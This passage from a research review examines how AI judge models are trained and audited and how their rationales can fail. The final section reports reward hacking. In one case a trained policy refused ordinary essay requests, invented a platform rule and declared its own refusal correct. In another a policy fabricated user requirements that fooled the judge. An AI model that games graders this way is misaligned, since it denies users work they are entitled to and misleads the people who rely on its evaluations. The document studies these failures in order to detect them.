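Chen, Zhao and colleagues' judge became more accurate overall, from 72.8% to 74.9%, but made more mistakes on the individual criteria that were supposed to support its verdicts. This decline is not universal. Lai and colleagues' smaller judge hardly changed on HelpSteer3 and got only slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

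### Why mathematics is different

Training a judge only on its verdicts can also improve its reasons a great deal. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to mark maths solutions step by step and then say whether the whole solution was right. The reward depended only on the overall verdict. With just 3,200 labelled solutions, one 4-billion-parameter model's score out of 100 for finding the first wrong step rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and another's rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

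They explain the result with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much the written reasoning $Z$ reveals about which steps are correct, $Y$, beyond what the model had computed before writing, $R$. The first term on the right is how uncertain the correct verdict $D$ is given $R$. The second depends on the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain $D$ remains given both $R$ and $Y$. All terms are in bits, and $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$.

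Suppose a judge of maths solutions starts with even odds that a solution is right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If its verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, at most 0.29 bits of that uncertainty remain after it reasons. Knowing which steps are correct nearly settles whether the solution is right, so assume that knowledge would leave only 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about which steps are correct.

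The bound applies to a choice between two open-ended answers if $Y$ stands for which criticisms are valid. Judges in the studies above were wrong on about a quarter of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, which lowers the bound by 0.81 bits. If knowing every valid criticism still left odds of 80 to 20 on which answer people preferred, that would lower it by another 0.72. The bound would then be 1 − 0.81 − 0.72 = −0.53. Because this is negative, accurate verdicts no longer guarantee sound reasons, though the reasons may still be sound. A shortcut that the model picks up before writing anything shrinks the first term and lowers the bound further.

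Fan and colleagues' results on AI agents fit this account. An agent's individual steps are less tightly linked to success, and the same method raised accuracy at finding an agent's first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. So an engineer can expect outcome-only training to teach a judge to check algebra, but has much less reason to expect it to teach a judge to criticize an essay carefully.

### Paying for reasons as well as verdicts

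To reverse the decline, Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the judge for recovering human points, with more credit for putting them near the top of its list. They used average precision:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

where $H$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people made four points, and a judge's first and third reasons match. At rank 1 the share is 1/1, and at rank 3 it is 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Had the matches been at ranks 1 and 2, it would have been 0.5.

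This formula does not penalise reasons added after the last match, and Wang, Liu and colleagues set no limit on the list's length during training. A judge could therefore gain by adding more criticisms at the end in case one matches. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose a measure that also penalises unmatched criticisms, because rewarding a judge only for the share of human points it recovered tended to cause reward hacking.

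The final reward is the reward for reasons multiplied by the reward for the verdict, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. A judge whose reasons receive a reward of 0.42 therefore gets 0.42 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0.

This hybrid reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, although outcome-only training had lowered it to 0.17. The judge had therefore mostly learned to make the kinds of points that HelpSteer3's annotators make. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, but the checklists contained only faults, so the reward never gave credit for praise.

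The hybrid judge was also more accurate than the outcome-only judge. It scored 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning comparisons. Wang, Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of chat models, the policy scored 41 before this training, 62 after training with the outcome-only judge and 69 with the hybrid judge. On the test's hard prompts, it scored 19 with the outcome-only judge and 21 with the hybrid judge, a difference that could be noise.

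Lai and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a judge earns 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale matches a reference, and 0 otherwise. They also found that a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate, and both trained policies that earned steadily rising rewards. But the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent tests, while the other improved. RRM-32B's rationales failed to match the reference for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

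Across all the judges tested, policy quality correlated at 0.95 with how often a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with verdict accuracy. The first correlation is strong, but it comes from a handful of judges and has an exception. Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse, yet the policy trained with that judge scored slightly higher on average than the one trained with the original 14B model (59.4 against 59.1).

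### When the verdict contradicts the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the verdict then contradicted the judge's rationale in 7.8% of cases. With a weighted sum that put 80% of the weight on the reasons and 20% on the verdict, the rate was 16.5%. Multiplying the two rewards reduced it to 0.9%.

When the two rewards are summed, a judge can get either one without the other. A rationale scored at 0.42 adds 0.33 to the total even if the verdict is wrong, and a correct verdict adds 0.2 even if the reasons are worthless. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge learned to optimise each part without linking them.

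Yet the judge trained on the weighted sum had the highest average accuracy, 85.5% against 84.6% for the judge trained on the product. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen a judge whose reasons contradicted its verdict about one time in six. A reader can see these contradictions, but could not see if a judge produced its reasons and verdicts separately and they agreed only because both tend to favour the better answer.

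*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards reasons only when the verdict is correct, to avoid separating the two. Human critiques are expensive, so the method trains a second model to write checklists, using 12,000 comparisons with critiques, then applies that model to 48,000 comparisons that have only a preferred answer. When all of the judge's attempts at a comparison fail, it revises one of them using the checklist. It isn't told which answer people preferred, so it can't simply switch its verdict and write reasons to fit.

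### Checking a rationale without a human one

A rationale can differ from the human one and still be good. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECERT, a method that scores rationales without a reference explanation. It uses language models to check three properties: whether the claims are true and the inferences valid (soundness), whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter (coverage), and whether what it establishes is enough to support the verdict (decision support). Some prompting methods require decision support at the time of judging, without any training.

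Decision support gives each criterion a weight and assumes the worst about anything the rationale leaves open. For coding and science questions the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge picks answer A and establishes only that A is clearer. In the worst case B wins on everything else, so the support for A is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. DECERT rescales this from 0 to 1:

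$$S = \frac{1 + (-0.70)}{2} = 0.15$$

If the rationale instead establishes that A is more correct and follows the instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score is 0.65. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three properties, so a serious failure in one lowers it.

Sun, Bai and colleagues collected eight judgments for each training comparison. When all eight verdicts were correct, outcome-only training would have had no basis for preferring one judgment over another. DECERT selected the best and worst rationales and trained the judge to prefer the better one. About 3,000 of its 8,000 training pairs came from these all-correct sets. Although no human rationales were used, adding these pairs raised the judge's score for matching human points from 0.22 to 0.26.

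They also edited one answer in each of about 1,000 comparisons to change an important issue in it, and checked whether the rationale reflected the edit. For the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, DECERT raised the share of rationales with an updated assessment from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. A judge that describes the answers accurately would do well on this test even if those descriptions had no effect on its verdicts.

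The results on position bias are better evidence of what drives the verdicts. Training also on the pairs in which both verdicts were correct raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that a judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Better reasons therefore came with less influence from the order of the answers, which is irrelevant to their quality, but some influence remained. After full DECERT training, the judge based on Qwen3-8B still changed its choice on 18.6% of HelpSteer3 pairs when the order was reversed.

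DECERT relies on models to find the important issues and check the claims. In a small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, models did badly at judging whole rationales without a human critique. Breaking the job into narrower checks may help. Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge reaches its decisions.

### Whose reasons are they?

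The same reservation applies to every method that rewards agreement with human reasons, because a rationale can match a person's reasons without reflecting what drove the verdict. A judge could learn to list the faults that people usually mention while still choosing answers by length. The judge would receive the full hybrid reward whenever the longer answer was also the better one.

Rewarding better reasons can make a rationale less faithful. Lai and colleagues give an invented example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other is clinical and cold. The judge picks the sympathetic answer "because it utilizes a bulleted list format", while the reference rationale is based on the answer's empathy. Lai and colleagues treat the judge's rationale as a failure, but if the bullets did drive the choice, that rationale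 was faithful. Training would teach the judge to write about empathy instead, whether or not it stopped responding to bullets.

This makes the decline under outcome-only training harder to interpret. If the judge had come to rely on surface features, as Wang, Liu and colleagues believe, the rise in remarks about style from 4% to 26% may partly mean that its rationales described more accurately what drove its verdicts. The hybrid reward brought those remarks down to 3%. That is an improvement if style had stopped affecting the verdicts, but if the judge had only stopped mentioning style, its rationales had become more misleading.

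Some evidence supports the more favourable interpretation. The hybrid judge did better on RM-Bench, where relying on style lowers accuracy, and its verdicts rarely contradicted its reasons. The checklists also include faults in the preferred answer, such as the missing "in advance" idea in the advertisements, so a judge can't earn full marks by mentioning only the points that favour its choice. Features such as headings are therefore less likely to determine which faults a judge reports, but they could still affect how it weighs the faults it lists.

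The reasons people give may not be their real ones either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. They chose the rightmost pair much more often than the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Researchers find the same pattern in AI judges with position bias. Unlike the shoppers, annotators compare answers with real faults, and their criticisms may be excellent reasons for a choice. But a judge trained to reproduce those criticisms learns how people justify their preferences, which may not be what caused those preferences.

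Reference rationales written by models can be even further from a record of how a decision was made. For two of Lai and colleagues' three benchmarks, and much of their training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after being told which answer was better. Those references are therefore post-hoc rationalisations, though they may be accurate about the answers. *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal sentences, reports that in early experiments a teacher model that knew the real judgment wrote explanations that reasoned backwards from it. When the teacher was instructed to reason forwards from the facts, the model trained on its explanations made better predictions.

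The researchers also tested whether the trained model responded to decisive facts. Legal experts changed one such fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug, and checked whether the predicted outcome changed as it should. The model whose teacher reasoned forwards passed markedly more often. A similar test could compare a judge before and after training on human reasons, by changing the faults it names and the features it no longer mentions, such as headings or length. If headings still changed its verdicts as often as before, the training would have improved its explanations while hiding one of its biases.

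## Can a judging procedure make the verdict follow from the stated evidence?

Training changes what a judge tends to write, but a trained judge can still decide for one reason and write down another. Some researchers have therefore tried making the judge record its evidence before scoring, having it score each criterion separately, or using a formula to compute the verdict from those scores.

### Evidence first, scores second

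*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested three judging procedures on 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr.

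Under direct judging, the judge picked a summary or declared a tie, then briefly explained why. Judging by criteria added an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under locked evidence, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, but gave no verdict. It then scored both summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and the scores decided the winner.

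The summaries could be labeled as the work of a language model or an older text-extraction program. The researchers hid the labels, showed the true ones, swapped them, or replaced them with credible-looking badges that carried no information. In another test, they showed swapped labels, recorded the judge's verdict, and then revealed the true labels. They also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The ranges below cover the five judges.

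| Procedure | Ties without labels | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | Shift towards the padded summary (points) | Shift towards the confident summary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| By criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 | 8–14 |
| Locked evidence | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 | 0–2 |

Locked evidence worked best throughout, and judging by criteria was worse than direct judging at resisting padding and a confident tone. Judges given criteria may mistake padding for completeness and a confident tone for fluency. Consistent with this, when one summary was longer, 48% to 70% of the rationales written under criteria echoed the padding, compared with 30% to 55% under direct judging.

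The criteria also did little to constrain the judge. The paper describes a separate score for each criterion, but under the printed instructions the judge gives a verdict and then a few sentences of explanation, as in direct judging. The padding result may also not extend to stronger models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little bias towards longer answers in 21 judges, including models released up to April 2026, though it tested only one set of instructions.

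### Did the judges follow the labels?

The raw counts don't fit the idea that direct judges obeyed the labels, although the 76% to 85% figure suggests it. Without labels, all five judges split roughly evenly between the two summaries. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons, both with the true labels and with the labels swapped. Qwen chose it 750 times under both labellings. Only Gemma and Llama chose it less often after the swap (1,000 to 800 for Gemma, 860 to 760 for Llama). Swapping the labels therefore shifted direct judging by 0 to 20 points, much less than adding labels did.

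Mistral chose the first summary every time under swapped labels. After the true labels were revealed, it changed 76% of its verdicts, switching away from that summary in about 760 comparisons. Yet when it saw the true labels from the start, it also chose the first summary every time. If both results come from the same pairs, Mistral can't simply have been following the labels. Perhaps a request to look again was enough to change its verdict. The study has no control that repeated the request with the same labels, which would have tested this.

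The locked-evidence judges changed few verdicts partly because they mostly declared ties, and a judge that always declared a tie would pass all of these tests. Ties were usually right for these summaries, so the study also needed pairs with a clear winner to show that the procedure doesn't hide real differences. It did compare model-written summaries with extracted ones, and the judges nearly always preferred the model-written ones, but the paper doesn't state which judging procedure was used.

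The paper's formal definition of faithfulness has a more basic problem. With $x$ for the texts, $r$ for the rationale and $v$ for the verdict, it requires

$$P(v \mid x, r) = P(v \mid x)$$

so that knowing the rationale adds nothing to a prediction of the verdict. A judge that attached the same weather forecast to every verdict would pass. A judge that picked A in 60 of 100 runs, and accurately explained each choice, would fail, because reading its rationale would move the probability of A from 60% to 0 or 100%. The judges in this study also ran at a setting that gives the same output for the same input. For any fixed input, both sides of the equation are then 0 or 1, and every rationale passes.

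The experiments don't rely on this equation. They test whether verdicts and rationales stay the same when a label changes, which the paper calls a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations. Faithfulness doesn't require this consistency, though, because a judge that preferred a summary for its label, and said so in its rationale, would be faithful but fail the test.

One of the main results about rationales is also doubtful. The paper reports that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. It measures the change as

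$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos}{2}$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity of two explanations on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 imply similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts should have a clearly positive similarity, so these figures probably come from some other calculation. If they are really similarities, the explanations hardly changed. The padding and confidence tests report changes of 0.08 to 0.28, which imply believable similarities of 0.44 to 0.84.

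The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't repeat its runs. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is about 3 points at most, so chance can't explain the gap between 76% and 22%. The differences under padding are less certain because they are only a few points.

### Hiding the answers from the final judge

In the printed locked-evidence instructions, the summaries and their labels remain in view throughout. A label can therefore influence the notes, and a feature that the notes omit can still influence the scores. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, closed the second route. One call to the judge recorded evidence about both answers without naming a winner. A second call received only that record, without the question or the answers, and gave the verdict. This does guarantee something:

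$$P(v \mid x, r) = P(v \mid r)$$

The answers can affect the verdict only through the record, so headings that left no trace in the record can't have affected the verdict.

With this guarantee, the judges agreed with people less often. On 1,500 comparisons from three sets of human preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people 76.0% of the time when it wrote out criteria, evidence and a verdict in one call, and 71.7% of the time when the verdict was based only on the record. GPT-5's agreement fell from 75.6% to 70.0%. The confidence intervals for these drops range from about 3 to 7 percentage points.

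Some of that lost agreement might be welcome, since people also have biases, and a record that leaves out style could remove a shortcut that matches human choices. But the verdicts also became less stable. Swapping the order of the answers changed 18.9% of Claude's verdicts under the lock, compared with 10.9% under direct judging. For GPT-5, the figures were 15.9% and 8.3%. The notes may have depended on which answer came first, and the extra call may have added random variation.

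Singh also tried having the judge take notes on each answer separately, and agreement fell further, to 67.3% and 69.2%. Perhaps a judge that sees one answer at a time can't tell which details will matter in the comparison. Another model checked whether Claude's explanations mentioned the criterion that had decided the human choice. It found that they did 73.4% of the time under direct judging, 65.2% with the lock and 62.1% with separate notes.

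Singh recommends keeping the record for review but letting the final judge see the answers as well. That would probably recover the lost accuracy, but the verdict would no longer be guaranteed to follow from the record, because the judge could again respond to something it never wrote down. Even the strict lock wouldn't expose the hypothetical judge of burn treatments, because which true points it wrote in its notes would still depend on headings.

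Fixing the criteria in advance leaves less room for that kind of selection. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that turns a rubric into a fixed specification, ties each score to passages in the text, and calibrates the results against human scores. Performance dropped when the researchers removed any of the three steps. Even with fixed criteria, a judge can still choose which passages to cite.

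### Overruling evidence on the page

A judge can still return a one-sided verdict when the evidence on record is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that check factual claims against evidence, a task close to grading. The judge could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caution about patients with lung disease wearing N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

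Four newer judges then assessed 150 claims that the benchmark AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. They gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the claims, even though their instructions strongly favored "conflicting". The instructions described four situations that call for that verdict, told the judge not to reduce such a case to a refutation, and gave three examples, all conflicting. When the instructions instead defined the four options neutrally, the judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the claims.

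Two of the judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both kinds of evidence on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. Where a one-sided verdict was right, GPT-5.6 Terra found both kinds on only 8% of claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 12%. The question may have prompted them to look for a conflict that had played no part in the original run. The other two judges failed checks that Xu had set in advance for this test.

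Xu then had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, and gave it that list along with the original evidence when it decided. In the table, a false alarm is a verdict of "conflicting" on evidence that points one way.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence | With its own list | False alarms | With its own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
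| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

The list helped three of the four judges, but much of GPT-5.6 Terra's gain came from answering "conflicting" more often. The test set exaggerates the benefit because Xu deliberately filled it with conflicting claims. AVeriTeC's development set has 38 conflicting claims and 427 with one-sided evidence. At those proportions, the list would prevent about 4 mistaken one-sided verdicts by GPT-5.6 Terra and cause about 47 mistaken "conflicting" verdicts. Only gpt-oss-120b improved with no measurable drawback, but 22% of its verdicts changed when it ran on another hosting service.

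When GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim, its own list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases. These lists usually contained two opposing items. An auditor can see from such a list what evidence the judge set aside, even though the list didn't change the verdict.

A one-sided verdict can be right, since strong evidence can outweigh weak evidence. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu, one called three conflicting and the other called two conflicting, with no claim in common. The lists leave out how the judge weighed the two sides, which an auditor would need to know to decide whether a verdict was reasonable.

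### The trade-off missing from the rationale

The same gap appears when a judge scores answers on several criteria. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 5 to the two answers about burns:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Total if accuracy counts 70% | Total if accuracy counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: covers dressings, wrong cooling time | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| B: right cooling time, no dressings | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

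With the same four scores, B wins under one weighting and A wins under the other. A rationale could list all four scores, describe both answers correctly and name either one as the winner. If the judge gave accuracy less weight whenever A had headings, the headings could decide the verdict without changing the scores or comments. A reader couldn't detect this from the rationale, because it doesn't include the weights.

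Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a test for whether a rubric supports a verdict. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric permits. Then

$$\text{A wins if } \min_{w \in W}\sum_k w_k x_k > 0, \qquad \text{B wins if } \max_{w \in W}\sum_k w_k x_k < 0$$

and otherwise the rubric supports neither. For the burn answers, if accuracy has weight $a$, A's lead is $-2a + 3(1-a) = 3 - 5a$. If the rubric allows $a$ to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the lead ranges from 1.0 to −0.5, so there is no supported winner. If accuracy must count for at least 0.65, A's lead is always negative and B wins. If the rubric requires only that every criterion count for something, an answer wins only by being at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

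To test whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues gave six open models, without reasoning, the exact result of comparing two answers on five yes-or-no criteria. The instructions told the models to declare the outcome undetermined if each answer won on at least one criterion, and explicitly banned majority voting. All six handled every clear win and every tie correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases with a trade-off. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria, so the choice matched the majority vote that the instructions banned.

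Reasoning nearly eliminated violations when the rule was explicit, with three models making 2 in 9,720 judgments. Ordinary rubrics often give no such rule. When GPT-6.1-sol judged simple answers with no stated trade-off, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it gave no premise that would justify the choice. It did better on more natural answers from MultiPref, a set of human comparisons. It named a winner in 36 cases where its own scores conflicted, and stated the trade-off in 29 of them.

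An auditor could try to infer a judge's unstated weights from many of its verdicts. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts its own criterion scores explain. It uses a regression that predicts the verdict from those scores, including their squares and combinations. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the explained share ranges from 74% for GPT-4o mini to 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. No fixed set of weights would reproduce most of the DeepSeek judge's verdicts. Either its weights change from case to case, or its verdicts depend on noise or on something outside the criteria.

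A test that sometimes declines to name a winner can still decide most comparisons. Pan and colleagues applied the strictest version of the test to 30,425 comparisons that people had scored on four criteria, and it decided 78% of them. Assuming that each criterion carried between 20% and 40% of the total weight raised this to 80.5%. The extra verdicts disagreed with people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the rest, so the assumption carried some risk. But it was written down, and anyone who disagreed with it could change it.

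### What a formula can't settle

When the weights are fixed and a program computes the total, as in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, the verdict follows from the criterion scores. The judge can't change the weights to favour an answer or overrule its own scores, and headings can influence the result only by changing a score. The procedure doesn't show why the judge gave each criterion its score.

Pan and colleagues show how much the verdict depends on those scores. They selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which four people had all found the same trade-off between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so the strict rule should have produced no winner. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores contained no trade-off. Scores also differ between people. The strict rule's result contradicted a person's overall preference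 0.6% of the time when it was applied to that person's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when it was applied to the average scores of three other people.

Criterion scores can also follow from the judge's overall impression, in which case the formula that combines them would return the preference the judge started with. Human raters show this halo effect when they give a generally good essay extra marks for spelling. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for the effect in 12 AI judges' scores for separate essay traits, after removing the part of each score that a statistical model could predict. What remained still had an average correlation of 0.26 between traits, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. One group of trained human raters showed a similar correlation and another showed almost none.

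*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time, following earlier advice on avoiding halo effects. This may slightly increase their bias towards their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers a little more when they were given criteria one at a time than all together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away.

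The bias appeared even where a program could check the criterion. Pombal and colleagues turned software tests into yes-or-no items, such as whether code would pass a given test. GPT-5 judged these items correctly 97% of the time overall. But when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if it had written the code itself than if an unrelated model had. Most other judges showed much smaller effects. Errors are harder to detect on items that need more interpretation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when advanced models checked detailed criteria for research and coding tasks.

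A fixed formula does make such problems easier to locate. If an auditor removes the headings from answer A and its total falls, at least one criterion score must have changed. If the completeness score fell, the headings had been raising it, whatever reason the judge gave for that score.

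## Can an exploited reward be found by reading the judge's rationales?

An auditor can test whether headings raised an answer's score by removing them and scoring the answer again, but first has to suspect the headings. Answers have far too many features to test them all. Even an unreliable rationale could be useful, because it only has to point to features worth testing. Its usefulness depends on how the exploit affects what the judge writes.

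| What the rationale contains | Invented example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open praise for the exploited feature | "B is better organised", about an answer full of needless headings | Counts over many rationales, because each one looks reasonable |
| A false claim copied from the answer | "The user wanted at most 50 words", when only the answer said so | The user's request and the answer, to check the claim against |
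| No mention of the feature | Praise for accuracy, when a closing compliment raised the score | An edit test, and some other way to decide what to edit |

An exploit can be visible in some of a judge's rationales and not in others. For example, if a judge rewards headings but praises them in only one rationale out of thirty, a reader can see the exploit only in that one.

### Praise that gives the exploit away

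*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to get higher scores from a judge. In one project, the judge rated software from 1 to 5. One library had working passwords written into its code and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive.

A programmer who read that rationale would see what a system could exploit. The judge had noticed that the code hid errors and treated this serious fault as a merit, so a system optimised against this judge could learn to hide errors everywhere. But Wahi already had expert scores for the same code, and without them it isn't clear that anyone would have picked out this rationale from many similar ones.

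In another project, a judge failed an AI agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon. An expert who reviewed the verdict saw that the judge had given the semicolon more weight than the illegal term. In this case, reading the verdict did expose a fault in the judge, although nothing had exploited it yet.

Good answers can also contain common exploits such as headings, so it helps to count how often rationales praise them at different points in training. If 12% of rationales praised structure early in training and 55% do now, the policy has probably changed how it lays out its answers. The count doesn't show whether the new layout helps users, so the auditor still has to read some answers or ask people to compare them. The comparison also requires the same judge throughout, because training a judge only on its verdicts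 can make it mention style more often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real investigation that counted words in answers rather than in rationales. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, staff checked its verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT. The increase didn't seem alarming, and they found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4. A playful "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

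Staff then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also tended to use the creature words.

The account doesn't mention any rationales or specify what kind of grader gave the reward. If the grader had written reasons, it might well have praised the playful imagery, and an engineer might have concluded that the reward was working as intended. Counting one odd word gave a much more specific clue than praise for playfulness would have. But the comparison of scores wasn't an edit test, so it can't show whether the goblins or other playful touches in the same outputs raised the scores.

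### When the judge repeats what the answer claims

A judge can also use false statements in an answer as reasons for its score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test of whether judges that reason are better for training models than judges that don't.

The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained much smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these small judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learnt to do by imitating the reference judge's. The researchers then trained policies on the small judges' scores and had the reference judge score the same policies as a check.

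Policies trained with judges that didn't reason soon got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose, which looked like success. One policy, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That was slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below o3 (92.4%).

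The policy had learnt to refuse. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy replied that platform rules did not allow it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, wrote that the refusal was correct, and invented a rule banning essays, personal development plans and text of any set length. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

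Their appendix includes the reference judge's reasoning about the refused essay. The judge accepted that a policy banned the essay, called the refusal correct, wrote "There's no adversarial content" and gave a 9. Its instructions were to check for content designed to win a high score and to give such answers a very poor one. The researchers reworded the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

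An auditor could detect the exploit by comparing the judge's reasoning with its instructions, because the reasoning relies on a policy that appears nowhere in those instructions except in the answer under review. Without the instructions, an auditor might assume that the ban was a real rule from elsewhere in the system. The reasoning may even be faithful, since the invented policy appears to have persuaded the judge, but the researchers didn't confirm this by deleting the policy and scoring the answer again.

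A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, made up user requirements instead. In one example, a user asked for a Python script to take a screenshot of a video every ten seconds. The policy supplied a script, then wrote a longer version of the request, as if the user had also asked for two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. It included an output that met these added requirements. GPT-4.1 listed them as the user's own and marked down the rival answer, from o3-mini, for not meeting them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

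Anyone who compared GPT-4.1's list with the user's one-sentence request would spot this trick in seconds. A developer could automate the check by having another model look for each listed requirement in the request. That model should see only the request and the rationale, because the planted text in the answer might fool it too.

Liu and colleagues don't show any reasoning from the small judges whose scores trained the policies, so it is unknown whether that reasoning would have revealed the exploit during training. The published examples come from the reference judge and GPT-4.1, which only evaluated the results. The researchers discovered the exploit by reading the policy's answers. The policy refused creative writing requests so often that anyone who read a few dozen of its answers would have noticed.

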